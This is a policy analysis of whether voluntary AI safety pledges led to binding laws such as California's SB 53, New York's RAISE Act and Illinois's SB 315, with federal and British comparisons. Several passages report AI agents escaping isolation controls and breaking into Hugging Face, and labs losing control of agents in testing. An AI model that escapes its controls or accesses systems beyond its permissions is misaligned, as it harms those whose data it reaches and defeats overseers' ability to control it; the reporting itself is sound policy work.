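As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against a developer under these rules, fined one or ordered one to withdraw a model. Its investigation of X over sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok, which began in January, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three the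 chairs named as examples of what the rules were for.

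## How did safety frameworks enter California's SB 53 and other state laws?

California's SB 53 requires large enough AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with no alternative way to comply. The state can fine them for failing to publish a framework or failing to follow it. By contrast, companies can comply with the EU AI Act without signing the Code of Practice. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

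### What SB 53 requires

The law covers two groups of companies, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

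All the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

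SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased model weights and the response to serious incidents. Most of these also appear in the Seoul text. SB 53 adds the risks of a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so a company cannot argue that the rules apply only once customers have the model.

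Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published 22 days after release, would have been late under this rule. Google might have argued that the model's "experimental" label made it exempt, because the law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that is hard to argue for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

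Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

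SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they do not apply to disclosures to journalists. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

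Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its framework, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

### How a company's own rules become law

SB 53 lets each company decide in its framework how dangerous a model may be, rather than setting a state limit. California can then punish a departure from the framework as a civil violation, not a crime. American meat rules work similarly, except that meat inspectors can take samples, whereas SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model.

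The table compares what happens under the Seoul commitments and under SB 53 when a large developer behaves in various ways.

| What the company does | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Breaks its promise; no penalty | Violation |
| Breaks its framework | Breaks its promise; no penalty | Violation |
| Makes a false statement about following it | No penalty | Violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
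| Sets a very high threshold | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loosens its framework | Allowed, with public reasons | Allowed, with a justification published within 30 days |
| Releases a model above its threshold without adequate safeguards | Breaks its promise; no penalty | Violation only if its framework rules this out |

The last row shows the biggest difference in substance. SB 53 has no equivalent of the promise about results in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. The law requires a framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, but not to say that the company would ever hold a model back. When METR compared frameworks in December 2025, Cohere's had no condition for halting.

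The law could also make frameworks vaguer, because lawyers who want to reduce a company's liability have a reason to remove figures from them. The attorney general can check a promise not to release a model that breaks into 30% of simulated networks, but has much less to check when a company lists thresholds it "may utilize", as xAI did. The ten required subjects limit this problem, since the state could argue that an empty description does not comply.

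Rewriting a framework is easier still. Under the law's plain wording, the invented company Alder could raise its threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. Until then, Alder could not claim to be following the old version, because that would be false, and its release report would have to summarise the assessments it had made. But SB 53 allows a longer delay than Anthropic's current policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

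California would need to prove 300 violations, each with the maximum fine, for the fines to equal the $300 million in profit that Alder would lose by delaying its model. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat one wrongful release as a single violation or as many.

### Where the idea came from

SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, was already before the California Legislature when companies signed the pledge at Seoul, so legislators did not need the pledge to give them that idea. After vetoing the bill, Newsom appointed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025. The Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and calls its approach "very light-touch".

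Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, gave the same account. On 9 July 2025 he expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill, with provisions that drew on the working group's recommendations and its principle of "trust, but verify", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under that principle, companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and the government gets enough information to check them. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

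The best evidence that SB 53 drew on voluntary promises is in the law's findings. The legislature found that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as good practice in the industry. It also found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Legislators therefore used the companies' frameworks to show that the duty was feasible and that voluntary action had not been enough.

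SB 53's findings mention the working group but not the Seoul commitments. The commitments may have helped indirectly, though less than their supporters hoped, since a practice is easier to describe as standard when ten or so companies follow it than when three do.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defend the law as a way to produce evidence while the risks are uncertain. They think early rules could entrench bad policy but waiting could leave people exposed. Some of the writers are close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. The writers nonetheless acknowledge that California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

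### The first dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level, and that OpenAI violated SB 53 by not putting them in place.

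OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It maintained that the framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work alone for long periods. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI also said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the framework's ambiguous wording.

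The Midas Project answered that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new model lacked this ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored the law, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

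SB 53 gives OpenAI only partial protection. Its good-faith exception covers false statements but not a company's failure to comply with its framework. However, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI wrote it. If the court found the wording unclear, it would have to choose between OpenAI's reading and the one an ordinary reader would reach in advance. SB 53 has no rule for making that choice.

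The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have since taken any public action over the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the law requires only that a company choose its own plan and be honest about following it. The dispute suggests that even this standard is hard to apply when the company has written its plan loosely.

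### A lawsuit under older laws

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the case could still include a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. The older laws also give Bonta more remedies. He is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.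 Under SB 53, he could seek only a fine for breaking a framework.

SB 53 was also a poor fit for the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considered this gap a mistake. A critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which falls well short of the first two. The third comes closest because the agents had escaped the controls meant to isolate them, but the state would also have to show deception.

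The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told investigators of more than 80. Most of these could have fallen outside the duty to report, which is why the definition matters. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that the suit appears to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

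The framework duty may apply to conduct that the incident rules miss, since frameworks have to cover internal use. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was part of the published framework, breaking it would violate SB 53 even if no one was hurt.

### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the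 legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

New York's amended RAISE Act copies California's $500 million revenue test. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As in California, large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them. The act also adds an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to require more detailed frameworks without a new statute, which California's emergency office cannot do.

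Illinois went further in checking developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

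| Measure | In force | Outside audits | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None | An office that can write rules; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Every year | Auditors independent of the developer |
| Great American AI Act, a draft in the US House of Representatives, June 2026 | Not enacted | Every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |

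In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the Illinois requirement to have a framework as also taking effect in 2028. The firm thinks the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

An audit makes a hidden breach much more likely to be found. The auditor can find that Alder ignored its 30% threshold, or that Birch never ran the test it described. But a compliance audit does not assess whether Birch's 60% threshold is too high, so Illinois has the same gap as California on weak frameworks.

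California's law does not require audits, although an Assembly committee proposed annual ones in 2025. Newsom has since signed two more bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, which does not name the bills. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and a Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reports.

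### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (replaces) it. The Trump administration and its allies have tried several times since 2025 to bring about such pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

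On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and withheld funding. The task force began work in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

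In March the White House asked Congress for a law instead. It proposed leaving states some powers, such as protecting children and preventing fraud, but argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). SB 53 regulates development, since its frameworks cover models that companies have not yet released.

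The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already pre-empted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits against it from xAI and the Justice Department. The administration's pressure may have worked in Colorado without a court ruling.

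The bills in Congress would replace the state laws with similar federal rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the draft in the table. It would require a "frontier AI framework" from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk has the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its daily fines would be much higher than California's and could reach about $90 million for one violation over the three months that Alder would have delayed its model.

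Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. As introduced, it would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text.

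The November elections make a weaker federal override of state laws less likely. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the safety protocol bill, still objected to the federal proposal's three-year limit on state laws, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wanted one national standard that companies could follow in every state.

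As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53. If Congress adopts Trahan's approach, courts or officials will have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer may differ by duty. For example, a federal law could require audits, which California does not, but give companies longer than California's 15 days to report an incident.

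## Did the pledges hasten binding rules or take their place?

California's legislators turned a voluntary company practice into a legal requirement. Britain, where the summits began, still has no law requiring developers to write or follow a safety framework. Voluntary pledges could have contributed to either result.

One view is that pledges lead to binding rules. Companies work out what a safety framework should contain, the practice becomes normal, and legislators then have a tested model to write into law. Ben Garfinkel and Dan Hendrycks hoped for this on the day the companies signed at Seoul. The opposing view is that pledges take the place of law, because ministers can present them as action, the public worries less, and ministers can then delay a bill the companies would dislike.

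| | If pledges are a stepping stone | If pledges are a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Governments that relied on pledges legislate sooner | They legislate later, or never |
| Content | Laws borrow from the pledges | Laws, where they exist, have other origins |
| Ministers' argument | Companies already do this, so a duty is reasonable | Companies already do this, so a duty is unnecessary |
| After companies fail | The government makes the promise compulsory | The government asks for another promise |

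### How much law would exist without the summits?

The content of the new laws modestly supports the view that the pledges were a stepping stone to binding rules. Drafters in Europe and California seem to have drawn on the companies' promises, but the AI Act, SB 1047 and three of the frameworks all began before the Seoul signing. Most of the duties in these laws would probably exist even without the summits, though drafters might have faced more argument about whether companies could meet them.

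There is less evidence that the pledges made any law come sooner. The AI Act itself set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, which came out about ten weeks late. In California, Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill four months after the Seoul signing and signed a weaker one a year later.

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, best fits the view that the pledges hastened binding rules. It passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after companies signed the Seoul pledges. Since January 2026 the act has required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But members of the National Assembly had been proposing AI bills since 2020, and the act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

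The White House list of 2023 led from pledge to rule fastest. The Biden administration announced those commitments while drafting an executive order and said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government their safety test results. Congress never passed the legislation, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order because California used it in both of its bills.

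### Britain's missing bill

In its June 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim without naming a bill. By September 2026 the government still had no such bill on its list of planned legislation, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

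Ministers have seldom cited the Seoul commitments as their reason for waiting, though the view that pledges replaced binding rules predicts that they would. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law, because training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to a civil lawsuit but is not banned. Narayan's argument also leaves out the models that matter most to British users, which companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

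The delay also has explanations unrelated to the pledges. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Nobody can say how much sooner, if at all, Britain would have legislated without the companies' promises.

The British government came closer to arguing that pledges could take the place of binding rules in September 2026, when it refused to create an emergency power to switch off AI models. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, quoted a spokesperson as saying that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, and that companies had a clear responsibility to build their products safely.

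Relying on that responsibility has caused problems for Britain. At Bletchley, developers promised to let governments test their new models. The Trump administration later asked American developers not to give the British institute models before release, and British officials had no legal power to insist on access. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

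A parliamentary committee drew the same lesson on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to unreleased models, disclosure of incidents or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British law. The companies had promised something, however loosely, at Bletchley or Seoul on six of them: thresholds, access to models, outside checks, controls during training, evidence before release and a point at which to stop. They had promised nothing at either summit on the other four: incident reporting, irreversible releases, liability and whistleblowers. The MPs therefore wanted binding rules to follow the pledges, as the stepping-stone view predicts, but a committee can only recommend them.

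### What Britain did after the incidents

The government began to act only after AI agents had broken into real systems that summer. On 4 September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). On 12 October, the government said it would look at strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider law, and at how to learn from near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

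It tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, sees much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The reach of the powers will depend partly on the secondary legislation.

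If Smith is right, Britain is gaining some of the powers that the companies' promises had substituted for, but the summits did little to bring this about. The amendment concerns cyberattacks and the security of essential services, and it followed actual break-ins. Neither account of it includes a requirement that companies publish thresholds or keep to them.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the government will pass the cyber bill, asks the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offers them independent evaluation by the institute. It does not mention a frontier AI bill. In the table's terms, Britain has responded to failure with both a new power and another request for voluntary cooperation.

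### Washington and Bern

The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest case of a pledge taking the place of a law. Outlook India describes it as an alternative to immediate regulation that lets Trump address public concern without the rules he opposes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development.

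The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn some of the measures into laws or regulations. The phrase sets no date and names no event that would trigger legislation. In 2023 the White House announced company pledges while it was already preparing an executive order. In 2026 it announced pledges six months after asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress had agreed, the companies' promises would have replaced a statute that California was already enforcing, which goes further than delaying a law.

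The Cato Institute is more hopeful and calls the accord a "building block" for regulation, noting that some proposals in Congress also combine internal controls with outside audits. But it points out that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that may eventually govern them. This is a drawback even when pledges do lead to law, because the first draft comes from the largest companies the law will regulate.

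Albert Rösti, the minister promoting the next summit in Geneva, openly favours self-regulation. He wants companies to set their own guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI, according to Blick (2026). He said he did not want to stifle innovation, that heavy regulation could keep firms away, and that Swiss direct democracy could absorb risks without it. He welcomed the American companies' decision to slow down, adding that serious damage would also ruin a company's reputation. He does not oppose every binding text, since Switzerland has signed the Council of Europe's convention, but for Geneva he is aiming for a joint declaration, which governments would develop further at the 2028 summit.

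### Why governments prefer pledges

Fear of losing business appears in all three cases, and some evidence supports it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the EU's rules can account for little more than the four-point difference, and other European laws may explain part of that. The loss of access is real but small, though it would matter more if a country needed the delayed model to repair its own software.

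Britain and Switzerland also have little leverage. The committee of MPs notes that most of the companies building the most advanced models are based in the United States or China. A government that cannot compel a company may do better by staying on good terms with it. But the EU regulates those same companies by setting conditions for selling in its market, and a medium-sized country can do this too if it accepts that some companies may stay away. The United States does have leverage, since most of the leading developers are American. Its reason for holding back is the race with China, which Trump has made a top national priority, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It also spends little on checking what companies do. Its testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

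### Why no summit has produced a treaty

White House official Michael Kratsios said at New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration, having refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Brookings infers that Washington may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. If so, a host that wants the United States to sign has a strong reason not to seek binding commitments.

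Other governments can hardly go ahead without the United States. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies develop frontier systems in the United States, "a little bit in China", and almost nowhere else, so nothing forces those two countries into a global conversation. Each also has reason to distrust the other, because a limit on training that only one of them kept would give the other the lead, and they have no agreed way to inspect each other's data centres.

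Scientific uncertainty gives them another reason to wait. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted a letter in which the British institute wrote that safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute thought that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it but remained "highly uncertain". Negotiators would struggle to write a numerical limit on that basis.

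Scientific uncertainty does not rule out a treaty, however. In March 1985, while scientists still disagreed about the damage to the ozone layer, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on any chemical. They added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Unsettled science can explain why an AI treaty would set no numerical limits, but politics better explains why there is no treaty at all. The United States pressed for the ozone limits but now opposes binding rules on AI.

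Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will chair the group. He has not said it would be binding, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

### The European carmakers' promise

A voluntary pledge by European carmakers led to a law, but only after ten years. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, compared with an EU average of about 186 grams in 1995. The Commission accepted the promise in place of a binding limit and made clear that it would propose a law if the industry failed. In 2000 the EU set up an official scheme to monitor new cars' emissions.

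The carmakers missed the target. The Commission had seen by 2007 that they would, and it proposed legislation. The regulation, adopted in 2009, set a limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for every gram above it on every car sold.

| EU average for new cars | Grams of CO₂ per km | Average cut per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | |
| 2008, the pledge's deadline | 154 | 2.5 |
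| 2013, under the regulation | 127 | 5.4 |

The industry met the binding limit two years early, and the annual cut had more than doubled. High fuel prices, recession and national car taxes helped. Part of the gain also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official tests and real driving widened from under 10% in 2001 to around 40% by 2015.

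This case supports both views. The pledge delayed a law for about a decade, as a substitute would. But it also established a common measure, and the monitoring that went with it showed that the industry had fallen short, which made the law easier to write and justify. The Seoul commitments have neither a common measure nor official monitoring, so legislators will find it much harder to tell if the companies are falling short.

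### Is a quick pledge better than a treaty that never comes?

Supporters of the summit pledges reply that an imperfect promise made now protects people more than a perfect agreement that governments never reach. They are right if the pledge does not delay anything better. If it does, whether they are right depends on how long the delay lasts.

Suppose a law would cut some yearly risk by a fraction b, while a pledge cuts it by a smaller fraction g. Without the pledge, the law would arrive in T years. The pledge then helps for T years, a gain of g × T, but each year by which it delays the law costs b − g. It does more good than harm only if the delay is shorter than

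d = g × T / (b − g)

Suppose a law would halve the risk and a pledge would cut it by a tenth. A pledge made four years before the law was due would do more good than harm if it delayed the law by less than a year, or by less than five years if the law was 20 years away. If the law would never have come, even a weak pledge would be better than nothing.

The reply therefore works well for a treaty. American opposition would have blocked one with or without the Seoul commitments, so the pledges probably did little harm there. It works less well for national law, which can come fairly quickly. California took about 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. If Britain could have legislated in two years, the same figures imply that delaying its bill by more than six months would have outweighed the pledges' benefits. By December 2026, 29 months had passed since the King's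 Speech, although the pledges may account for only a small part of that wait.
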